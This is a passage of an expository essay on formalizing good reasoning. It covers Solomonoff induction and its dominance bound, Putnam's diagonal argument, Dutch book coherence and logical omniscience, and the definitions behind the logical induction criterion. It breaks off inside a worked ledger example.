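# From Solomonoff dominance to logical induction's inexploitability criterion: a template for formalizing philosophy

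## What a formal definition of good reasoning has to provide

A formal definition of good reasoning states mathematically what it takes to reason well, precisely enough for someone to check a given reasoner against it. The reasoner may be a person, a computer program or an idealised procedure that nobody could run. The best-developed definitions concern prediction and belief. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that averages the forecasts of every hypothesis a program can express. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead states a test for reasoners who assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and proves that a program can pass it.

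Mathematics shows why a formal definition of good reasoning is needed. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are two apart, as 17 and 19 are. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved a weaker statement, that some gap below 70 million recurs infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to believe the conjecture a little more after this result, and they ask how much more they should have believed it. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), mathematicians had lowered the bound on the gap to 246 by 2014. In 2026 it fell to 240, then 212, then 186, the last two steps with the help of AI systems, but the conjecture remained open. Each step looks like evidence for the conjecture, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is.

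Hunches of this kind can be well founded. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the primes are distributed, was true. They had no proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge produced one with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) poses the general task as two questions: what criteria make an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements reasonable, and how easy is it to find an assignment that meets them?

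Researchers without a definition usually rely on desiderata, properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen from earlier work. One is that about 30 per cent of the claims to which a reasoner assigns 30 per cent probability should turn out true; another is that a program should be able to carry out the method. Such a list helps, but its items can conflict, as three of the seventeen do, and a reasoner could satisfy every item on a consistent list and still fail in some way that nobody thought to include. A definition should determine whether a given reasoner satisfies it, some reasoner must be able to satisfy it, and the desiderata should follow from it as theorems.

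The hope of formally defining good reasoning in philosophy owes a good deal to the computer scientist Wei Dai. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) argued that people who want to build an AI that is safe for humanity must either solve most of philosophy's outstanding problems or work out what philosophy is and how to program a machine to do it, and judged the second slightly easier. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explained the underlying worry that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale. Wei Dai holds that we understand "doing math" and "doing science" better than doing philosophy, and wants us to understand philosophy at least as well. One commenter on the 2019 essay did not see how we could ever know that we had succeeded. A definition that specified what counts as success would address this, if anyone could write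 one.

### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0, for certainly false, to 1, for certainly true. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow exactly as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A reasoner's prior consists of the credences it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes how those credences change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

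P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H | E) is the credence in H after learning E, and P(E | H) is the credence that E would occur if H were true.

The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gave an example from school geometry. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure it is correct. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, which flattens the cone into a ring, your formula gives the correct area of the ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this check. Suppose your credence that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway was 10 per cent. Then your credence that it would pass was 50 + 10 = 60 per cent, and your new credence in the formula is 50 / 60, or about 83 per cent.

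Bayes' rule leaves the prior open, so two people can follow it perfectly and still draw different conclusions from the same check. A more doubtful person who starts with a prior of 0.1, and agrees that one wrong formula in five would pass, rises only to about 0.36 after the check.

### Computability and polynomial time

A task is computable if some program completes it correctly, in finitely many steps, for every input. Finding the nth digit of π, for example, is computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running is not computable, because any program for the task fails on some inputs.

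Computability sets no limit on the time a program may take. The longest calculation of π so far produced 314 trillion digits in roughly 110 days, according to ScienceAlert's *Pi Day*. Yuan's example is the digit at position 10^100. A similar program would eventually find it, but nobody has the resources to run it for that long.

Computer scientists therefore use a stricter notion, polynomial time. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Checking a list of sentences for duplicates by comparing every pair takes polynomial time, and a list of 100 sentences needs 4,950 comparisons. But trying every way of marking 100 sentences true or false takes 2^100 steps, about 10^30, and each further sentence doubles that number. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem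 of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call a sequence efficiently computable when a program can produce its nth item in time polynomial in n.

### The classical Dutch book argument

The best-known attempt to say which credences are reasonable goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it treats credences as betting prices. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, a reasoner with credence 0.6 in the claim should regard 60 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket.

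Now suppose the reasoner has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. A bookie sells the reasoner a ticket on each claim, for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the reasoner collects $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences are 0.4, the bookie instead buys the two tickets from the reasoner for 80 cents and collects $1, so the reasoner again loses 20 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds but together guarantee the reasoner a loss.

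The axioms of probability rule such credences out. No credence may be negative, every tautology gets 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences. The Dutch Book theorem says that a bookie can choose bets that guarantee a loss for anyone whose betting odds break these axioms. That alone would not be a reason to obey them, since people who obey them might be just as vulnerable. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose odds obey the axioms. De Finetti called credences coherent when they are safe in this way.

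The argument has well-known weak points, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses in detail. A reasoner can decline to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek also noticed that incoherent odds can guarantee a gain: if the bookie buys both rain tickets at 60 cents each, the reasoner makes 20 cents whatever the weather. Hájek repairs the argument by letting reasoners accept bets that look better than fair as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner can then also take a sure gain when someone offers it, so incoherence no longer has a special advantage to offset the sure loss. Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the sure loss only reveals the inconsistency, and it matters little whether anyone actually bets.

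### Why the classical standard requires logical omniscience

A more serious difficulty is that the laws of probability leave no room for uncertainty about what follows from the axioms a reasoner accepts. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so given those axioms every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally certain about the digit. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the claim must have probability 0. Anyone who has not worked out the digit would give the claim a probability of about 0.1, which violates the laws in both cases.

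In betting terms, the reasoner who says 0.1 will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookie who has looked up the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7, making a certain 90 cents, and otherwise sells the reasoner one, making a certain 10. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out, the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. To be safe from every such bookie, the reasoner would have to be logically omniscient, which Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes as knowing all tautologies and all the logical consequences of what one knows.

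Ordinary ignorance concerns facts we have to observe. If a computer runs a program we know on an input chosen by a hidden coin toss, we have to look at the coin, and Bayes' rule handles what we see. If the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, there is nothing to look at, and we can settle the matter by thinking. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. The classical theory doesn't allow for it. Corfield's geometry example is natural, but it also breaks the rules, because a coherent reasoner could never have assigned a mathematical formula probability 0.5.

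The axioms can be read as requiring credence 1 only for the tautologies of propositional logic. This weaker requirement excludes the digit of π, but it also excludes other logical truths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reasoner who bets against one of those is still sure to lose, so the converse theorem no longer guarantees that everyone who obeys the axioms avoids such losses. No program can meet a requirement that covers all logical truths, since no procedure decides in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Even the weaker requirement can take a lot of computation. The obvious way to check whether a formula with n variables is a tautology runs through all 2^n combinations of true and false, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works in every case.

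The standard also ranks reasoners oddly. Someone may have to quote odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. Quoting 0.5 guarantees a loss, while guessing 0 or 1 might avoid one, yet 0.5 seems the more sensible credence. Leonard Savage made a related complaint, which Hacking quotes at the start of a paper: a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

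Wei Dai ran into the same gap in 1999, in a puzzle sent to a mailing list. You wake up in a universe of twenty people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all have the 100!-th digit of π, which is far too remote to compute. You learn your own number and have to guess the digit. Your own number seems the best guess, and Ross F., in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, put the chance that it is right at 55 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure if you start by assigning each digit a probability of 0.1 and assume you are equally likely to be any of the twenty people. Wei Dai also wanted to know what principles could justify the conclusion. Classical probability theory cannot justify it, because it does not allow you to assign 0.1 to each possible value of a fixed digit of π.

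Hacking and others proposed a looser rule, under which a reasoner need not respect an implication until someone has proved it. This removes the impossible demand but barely constrains beliefs about unproved claims. A reasoner who was 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that a remote digit of π is a 7 would break no rule until someone proved what the digit was. Savage wanted the probability to be about 10 per cent, as does nearly everyone else, but that preference isn't based on a theorem. Mathematicians suspect that all digits of π occur equally often in the long run, but, as Eurasia Review's *Pi* notes, they have not proved it.

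### Stating a criterion or fixing a prior

Coherence, then, is too strict about logic but very lax about matters of fact. A person who starts out 99.9 per cent sure that every coin has two heads can be coherent. Before the coins are tossed, no bookie can use those odds to construct a set of bets that is sure to make the person lose money.

One can repair the standard by stating a better criterion, meaning a condition that a reasoner either meets or fails, whatever algorithm it runs. The ban on Dutch books is already such a criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues keep its general shape but consider only bookies whose betting strategies a program can generate in polynomial time. Many different reasoners may meet a criterion, and the person proposing it need not say in advance how any of them works. That person does have to show that some reasoner can meet it, because otherwise it is useless as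 a standard for real reasoners. They also have to show that meeting it guarantees something worth having, because a criterion that nearly everything meets hardly separates good reasoning from bad.

The older approach defines good reasoning as updating a fixed prior by Bayes' rule, which then determines every later credence. One can judge any other reasoner by how far its predictions fall short of those the prior yields. Anyone who proposes such a definition has to defend the choice of prior, because everything else depends on it, and an agent built this way cannot revisit that choice. Wei Dai pointed out in 2010 that an agent maximising expected utility with a universal prior, the kind Solomonoff proposed, could not realise it if the prior were wrong.

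## Starting from a prior: Solomonoff induction and dominance

Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each symbol appears, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Such sequences can encode almost any stream of observations. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence, and therefore to the next symbol after any sequence. The predictor averages over a short list of hypotheses in the same way as over the full list, so three are enough to show how the averaging works.

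### Averaging three hypotheses

Suppose the symbols might come from tosses of a fair coin, might all be 1s, or might alternate, starting with a 1. The prior gives the coin a weight of 1/2 and the other two hypotheses 1/4 each. The mixture M assigns to a sequence x the weighted average of the probabilities that the three hypotheses assign to it:

M(x) = 1/2 × coin(x) + 1/4 × ones(x) + 1/4 × alternating(x).

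If the first four symbols are 1111, the coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/16, "always 1" gives it 1, and the alternating hypothesis gives it 0, so M(1111) = 1/32 + 1/4 = 0.28125. The probability that the fifth symbol is also 1 is M(11111) divided by M(1111). Since M(11111) = 1/64 + 1/4 = 0.265625, that probability is about 0.94.

Bayes' rule gives the same number by updating the weights after each symbol. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table shows the weights just before each symbol.

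| Symbol | Coin | Always 1 | Alternating | Probability of a 1 | Loss if a 1 appears (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2nd | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 4th | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5th | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The last column scores the predictions. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that appears loses log2(1/p) bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. A prediction made with certainty has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. Over the first four symbols the mixture loses 1.83 bits in total, while "always 1" loses nothing.

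### Dominance and the loss bound

The mixture could not have lost much more than that. Each hypothesis μ with weight w contributes w × μ(x) to the average, and the other contributions cannot be negative. So for every sequence x,

M(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

This property is dominance: the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that μ gives it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive predictions, and logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total loss on x is log2 of 1 over the probability it gives to x. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

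total loss of M ≤ total loss of μ + log2(1/w).

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the extra loss regret and derives the bound in one line. In the example, "always 1" has weight 1/4, so the mixture never falls more than two bits behind it. If the 1s continue forever, M(x) falls towards 1/4 and the mixture's total loss rises towards two bits without reaching it. If a 0 had followed three 1s, only the coin would have given the sequence a nonzero probability. The mixture would have lost five bits and the coin four, and the difference of one bit is exactly log2 of 1 over the coin's weight.

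If a hypothesis has a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the hypothesis's by more than 20 bits. Over a million symbols, that averages at most 0.00002 bits per symbol. If the hypothesis predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss.

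The derivation uses no assumption about where the sequence comes from, so the bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses to make the mixture perform badly.

### From three hypotheses to every program

Solomonoff's list contains every hypothesis that a program can express, and a program of L bits gets a weight of 2^-L. To keep the total weight at most 1, the programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin for each bit and stop as soon as the bits form a complete program, the chance of getting any particular L-bit program is 2^-L, and the chances of all the programs together cannot exceed 1. The three hypotheses above have the weights they would get if their programs were 0, 10 and 11.

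No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Listing all programs is easy, but some never produce an output on some inputs, and no general method can identify which ones. In 1964, Solomonoff described a mixture over the computable hypotheses and noted that it is not itself computable. A few years later Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous by also admitting the programs that sometimes produce no output.

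A program that prints five 1s and then runs forever without printing anything more gives probability 1 to the sequence 11111 but probability 0 to both 111110 and 111111. Mathematicians call an assignment that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure. The semimeasures on Levin's list are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The approximating program runs all the candidate programs for longer and longer, and whenever another one produces the sequence, it adds that program's weight to its estimate. The estimate rises toward the true value, but nobody can tell at any stage how far away it still is.

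The mixture over this whole list is the universal semimeasure. It dominates every hypothesis on the list, and it is on the list itself.

Two guarantees follow. If some computable process, random or not, generates the data, then the predictions converge with probability 1 to that process's probabilities. Sterkenburg calls this reliability. It depends on the data having a computable source, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as anyone knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The loss bound, which Sterkenburg calls optimality, holds for any data but compares the mixture only with computable predictors, none of which beats it by more than a constant. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method is sure to succeed, and wanted to show that induction succeeds whenever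 success is possible.

The constant can be large. If a predictor's shortest program is a billion bits long, the guarantee is that Solomonoff induction loses at most a billion bits more than that predictor. Assigning probability 1/2 to every binary symbol loses one bit per symbol, so it meets the same guarantee for the first billion symbols.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam identified the main obstacle in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic published in 1963. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine". Putnam required such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable, since otherwise it would hardly be a method, but no predictor can meet both requirements.

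Any computable predictor p fails to dominate some computable hypothesis. To show this, we build a binary sequence one symbol at a time. At each step we run p on the symbols so far, and the next symbol is 0 if p gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Since p is computable, so is the sequence. But p never gives more than 1/2 to the symbol that appears, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. The program that builds the sequence can also predict it with no loss, so after n symbols p is at least n bits behind that program. This gap has no limit, so p does not dominate the hypothesis that the program computes.

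We can apply the argument to the mixture of three. The mixture gives the first symbol a 75 per cent chance of being a 1, so the rule picks 0. That refutes both "always 1" and the alternating hypothesis, leaving only the coin. From then on the mixture gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and the rule picks 1 every time. The resulting sequence, 0111111…, has an obvious pattern, but the mixture never stops treating it as coin tosses. Adding "a 0 and then only 1s" to the list fixes this failure, but the enlarged mixture is still computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own.

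Solomonoff's mixture detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Levin's version seems to avoid this problem by requiring only that a semimeasure can be approximated from below. The universal semimeasure meets this requirement and dominates every semimeasure that does. One might then accept approximation from below as close enough to computability.

Sterkenburg shows why this fails. A prediction is the ratio of two probabilities, as in the division above that gave 0.94, and when both are rising estimates, their ratio can go up or down. Another diagonal argument proves that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. If they could be, we could feed the predictor 1s and compute estimates until one put the probability of the next 1 above 1/2. This would have to happen at some point, because "always 1" is a computable pattern and the predictor learns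 all of those. We could then make the next bit a 0, go back to feeding it 1s, and repeat the procedure forever. The whole sequence would be computable, yet infinitely often the predictor would give more than 1/2 to a 1 just before a 0 arrived. It would therefore never learn the sequence, which contradicts its learning every computable pattern.

The predictions are computable only in the limit. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Lowering the requirement again to admit every predictor of this kind does not help either, because Putnam's original argument then works using a device that decides which programs halt.

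Anyone using the predictor would have to stop refining the guesses at some point and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, the approximations don't help in practice. If we instead drop the demand for computability and keep only reliability, Sterkenburg points out, the plain mixture over computable hypotheses would do just as well, and it doesn't leak probability. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

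### The choice of machine

The weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the language the programs are written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Wei Dai finds it puzzling that a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, involves this free choice, and asks whether complexity is subjective.

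The choice of universal machine has a limited effect, because any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter. If the interpreter is c bits long, every program becomes at most c bits longer on the new machine, and its weight shrinks by a factor of at most 2^c. The two semimeasures therefore dominate each other, and their total losses on any sequence differ by at most a constant. However, no single constant works for every pair of machines.

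A universal machine could encode "ten 1s and then only 0s" in two bits and "always 1" in a hundred. After ten 1s, the switch to 0s is still favored by odds of 2^98 to 1, so based on these two hypotheses, the predictor assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the predictor recovers, and its mistake adds no more than about a hundred bits to its total loss over all time. This machine is contrived, but the theory justifies all universal machines equally, by the same guarantee, and gives no grounds for calling any one of them natural.

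The comments on Wei Dai's post include several attempts to remove the choice of machine. One proposal was to average over all machines, but this requires a probability distribution over infinitely many machines, and choosing that distribution raises the same question. Another commenter was content to pick a machine that looked simple, such as Turing's, and did not doubt that it was within a few thousand bits of the right one, "whatever that means". Someone asked why the commenter did not doubt this, and the page shows no reply.

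Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that the theory depends on simplicity at all. Changing the machine amounts to changing the weights, and one can define the same family of universal semimeasures without mentioning program length. The guarantees follow from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. In the three-hypothesis example, the loss bound would still hold, with different constants, whether "always 1" had the largest weight or the smallest. Sterkenburg had already concluded in a doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), that the theory does not justify Occam's razor.

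### Convergence and approximation as defences

Defenders of the theory have a standard reply to each difficulty. They answer the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, then every universal semimeasure converges with probability 1 to the true probabilities, so they all come to agree. (Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never come together.) Defenders answer the charge that nobody can compute the predictor by saying that one can approximate it, for instance by capping the number of steps a program may run.

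According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth has argued that nobody can use both replies at once. The uncomputable originals converge, but every computable approximation has a diagonal sequence that it never learns, and two approximations may fail on different sequences. For example, a computable process generates the sequence 0111111…, but the mixture of three hypotheses assigns probability 1/2 to the next 1 forever. The enlarged mixture, which also contains "a 0 and then only 1s", comes to assign it a probability near 1, so more data will never bring their predictions together.

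Even a predictor that uses only three or four hypotheses can count as an approximation to one that uses all of them, however poor it seems. Sterkenburg points out, in a different context, that for any computable predictor there is a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor approximates the ideal. Approximations might well converge if acceptable ones all had to miss the same sequences. But their users would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which is the sort of assumption a universal prior was meant to avoid.

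In 1997, Solomonoff defended the uncomputable ideal as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Nobody can meet it, but it gives us something to aim for, and larger computers can come closer to it. Philosophers defend other unattainable norms, such as logical omniscience, in a similar way. The defence is reasonable up to a point, since an unattainable ideal may still settle which of two attainable methods is better. This ideal rarely does, because every computable approximation lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive, and the theory does not rank approximations by how well they perform in the time available. Sterkenburg thinks the resulting advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether it required so much mathematics.

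Work by Mingard and colleagues in 2025 illustrates the difficulty. They reported that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, meaning functions whose descriptions a common compression method can shorten. They saw a similarity with Solomonoff induction and hoped its optimality might help explain why trained networks predict well on new data. Sterkenburg finds the bias towards simple functions interesting but does not think Solomonoff's theory adds to the explanation. The networks are computable, so they favour some patterns at the expense of others, and an explanation must show why the patterns they favour are common in real data.

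### Whether the reasoner could find its prior wrong

Wei Dai (2005) objects to the ideal itself, and the objection would remain even if we could compute it. In *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, meaning they correctly determine whether any given program will ever stop. We may not look inside, but our scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it passes. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior and forbids it. No program can do what the aliens claim, so the AI gives the claim a probability of zero. Bayes' rule never raises a zero, so the AI attributes the sample's perfect record to luck.

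A stronger prior fails in the same way. If it covers everything a computer with such a box could do, it gives probability zero to boxes that solve the halting problem for those computers. Wei Dai once hoped to avoid this by measuring complexity in the language of set theory, where a hypothesis needs a short description but no program. That prior still rules out a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong language can define truth for its own statements, so the device has no description in that language.

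Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gives a more general argument. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, and any absurdly small probability that has a short name, there is a smallest number to which P gives less than that probability. This description of the number is short, once P is given, so a prior that favours whatever has a short description ought to give the number a fair chance. P does not, so P is not universal. Dai also put the point in terms of dominance. One can define a second distribution that gives reasonable probabilities to a series of such numbers, while P's probabilities for them eventually fall below any fixed fraction of those, so P does not dominate the second distribution. As in Putnam's argument, the argument uses the definition of P to construct something that P handles badly.

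The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of predicting the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If our own reasoning is computable, it is included in the mixture, along with whatever we think about uncomputable things. The loss bound supports this reply because it holds for every sequence, computable or not.

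A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* shows how the reply works for the aliens' box. One strategy for predicting when programs will stop is to ask the box about each one. If the answer is that the program never stops, the strategy predicts at every step that the program will keep running. Otherwise, it allows a small chance of stopping at each step. A computer can follow this strategy because it only has to read the box's answers, so the strategy has a positive weight in the mixture. That weight grows if the box keeps being right. The AI in the story would thus come to rely on the box's answers when predicting how programs behave, although none of its hypotheses describes the box as solving the halting problem.

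I find this a convincing answer as far as predictions go.

 It leaves open how well the reasoner would act.

The loss bound limits only total log loss, and a reasoner can do well by that measure and badly by others. Wei Dai imagined a being with uncomputable powers that always picks the symbol the universal predictor considers less likely. The predictor then never guesses correctly, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied, also correctly, that the predictor's probabilities would drift towards 1/2 and that its log loss would end up only a finite number of bits worse than that of someone who treated the symbols as coin tosses.

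Wei Dai then used the busy beaver numbers to construct an example without an adversary. BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can print before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. The sequence in the example consists of runs of 1s of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with a 0 after each run. In every round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is a 0, and a bet on 1 pays 2^-100 whatever the symbol is.

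A person who knows the rule can see that the runs soon become so long that the tiny sure payments add up to far more than the single prize at the end, so they bet on 1 every time, even though they can't compute when any run will end. A player using the universal prior keeps assigning a probability above 2^-100 to a 0 at places with a short description, such as the point where the current run is twice as long as the last one. The player bets on 0 at each of these places and gets nothing. The player also misses the true end of a long run, because it has no such short description, and so falls behind the person without limit.

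One commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* objected that the person starts out knowing the rule while the other player has to learn it. Wei Dai answered that the prior's defenders had claimed it would match any computable agent, even one with a head start. That claim holds for decisions when the environment is computable, but the game shows that it can fail otherwise. Yudkowsky conceded that in a world with uncomputable features, someone who reasons in symbolic logic might make better decisions, though not better predictions of experience. Nobody knows whether our world has such features, so it is hard to judge how much the failure matters in practice.

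The reply about prediction also does not answer part of the original complaint. People proposed the universal prior, argued about it and found reasons to doubt it. A reasoner that only applies Bayes' rule to that prior might predict every word of the argument, but predicting that someone will call a prior wrong is different from agreeing, and no step in the procedure replaces the prior. Another commenter pointed out that the same kind of diagonal argument defeats every formal prior, so it gives no reason to prefer another prior to Solomonoff's. Wei Dai accepted that the problem was general, but had concluded in the 2009 discussion that the universal prior gave us no reason to stop looking for something better, since it was not guaranteed to be best for either belief or action.

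## Starting from a criterion: traders, markets and exploitation

The logical induction criterion describes a betting game between a reasoner and a large class of opponents. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no opponent can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. The criterion doesn't specify a prior or a rule for updating. The game derives from the Dutch book argument, and much of the difficulty in defining it is deciding which opponents to admit.

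### Which bookies a reasoner should be safe from

The classical bookie may use any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking proposed a weaker bookie, who knows no more than the reasoner. He meant knowledge in a narrow sense, in which someone can know p, know that p implies q and know how to draw such inferences, but still not know q because they have never drawn this one.

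Eells replied in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that this requires too little. If the reasoner has not noticed that its credences are incoherent, Hacking's bookie has not noticed either and cannot profit from the incoherence. People would count as rational as long as they were unaware of their incoherence, and they would be safer if they examined their beliefs less.

Eells also criticised a proposal by Daniel Garber, which required certainty about every tautology of a chosen language but not about other logical truths. Some tautologies are too long for anyone to recognise, while "everything that is F is F" is obvious but not a tautology in this sense. Eells concluded that which logical facts a rational person must recognise should depend on how complex those facts are, but did not try to develop a measure of that complexity.

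Garrabrant and colleagues measure something slightly different, the time a program needs to construct the bets. The limits on the bookie no longer depend on what the reasoner has noticed, so the reasoner's ignorance does not protect it from exploitation.

### The definitions in order

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P1, P2, …, one for each day. Pn(φ) is the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ on day n. It is also the price in dollars at which the reasoner must buy or sell shares in φ, each worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

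Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet that has a row for every sentence and gains a column every day. The numbers written so far record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out with more computation. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen 1s is.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D1, D2, D3 and so on, each including the one before. The sets grow like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, Dn consists of all theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that have a proof of at most n characters.

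A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if the values of compound sentences follow from the values of their parts by the rules for connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dn true. Propositional consistency depends only on the connectives, so a sentence that begins "for every number" is treated as having no parts and can take either value until Dn settles it. A plausible world can therefore assign true to a mathematically impossible sentence, such as one that gives a wrong digit of π, until the deductive process rules it out.

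A trading strategy for day n lists some sentences and gives, for each, a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. The formulas may use any price up to and including day n's. They combine prices and fixed numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a safe form of division, and all of these operations keep the order a continuous function of the prices. The formula max(0, P6(φ) − P7(ψ)), for instance, orders 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7. If the formulas give the numbers ξ1 to ξk for the sentences φ1 to φk, the day's trade is

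T = ξ1 × (φ1 − Pn(φ1)) + … + ξk × (φk − Pn(φk)).

Each bracket stands for one share bought at the day's price. Suppose a market prices φ at 50 cents and "not not φ" at 60. Under one strategy, a trader buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with that number equal to the price gap in dollars. Here the trader buys 0.1 shares for 5 cents and sells 0.1 shares for 6. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, which leaves a profit of 1 cent.

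A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the nth strategy in time polynomial in n. The program's only input is n, so it writes the strategy as formulas that take the prices as inputs.

Adding up a trader's trades through day n, and valuing the shares in a world W, gives the trader's net worth on that day according to W:

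W(T1 + T2 + … + Tn).

The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound across all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor over D.

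### A ledger

Suppose a market prices each theorem in an easily generated series at 60 cents until the deductive process proves it. A trader buys one share in a theorem, waits for its proof, and then buys a share in another unproved theorem.

| Event | Total paid | Proved shares | Unproved shares | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st purchase | $0.60 | 0 | 1 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
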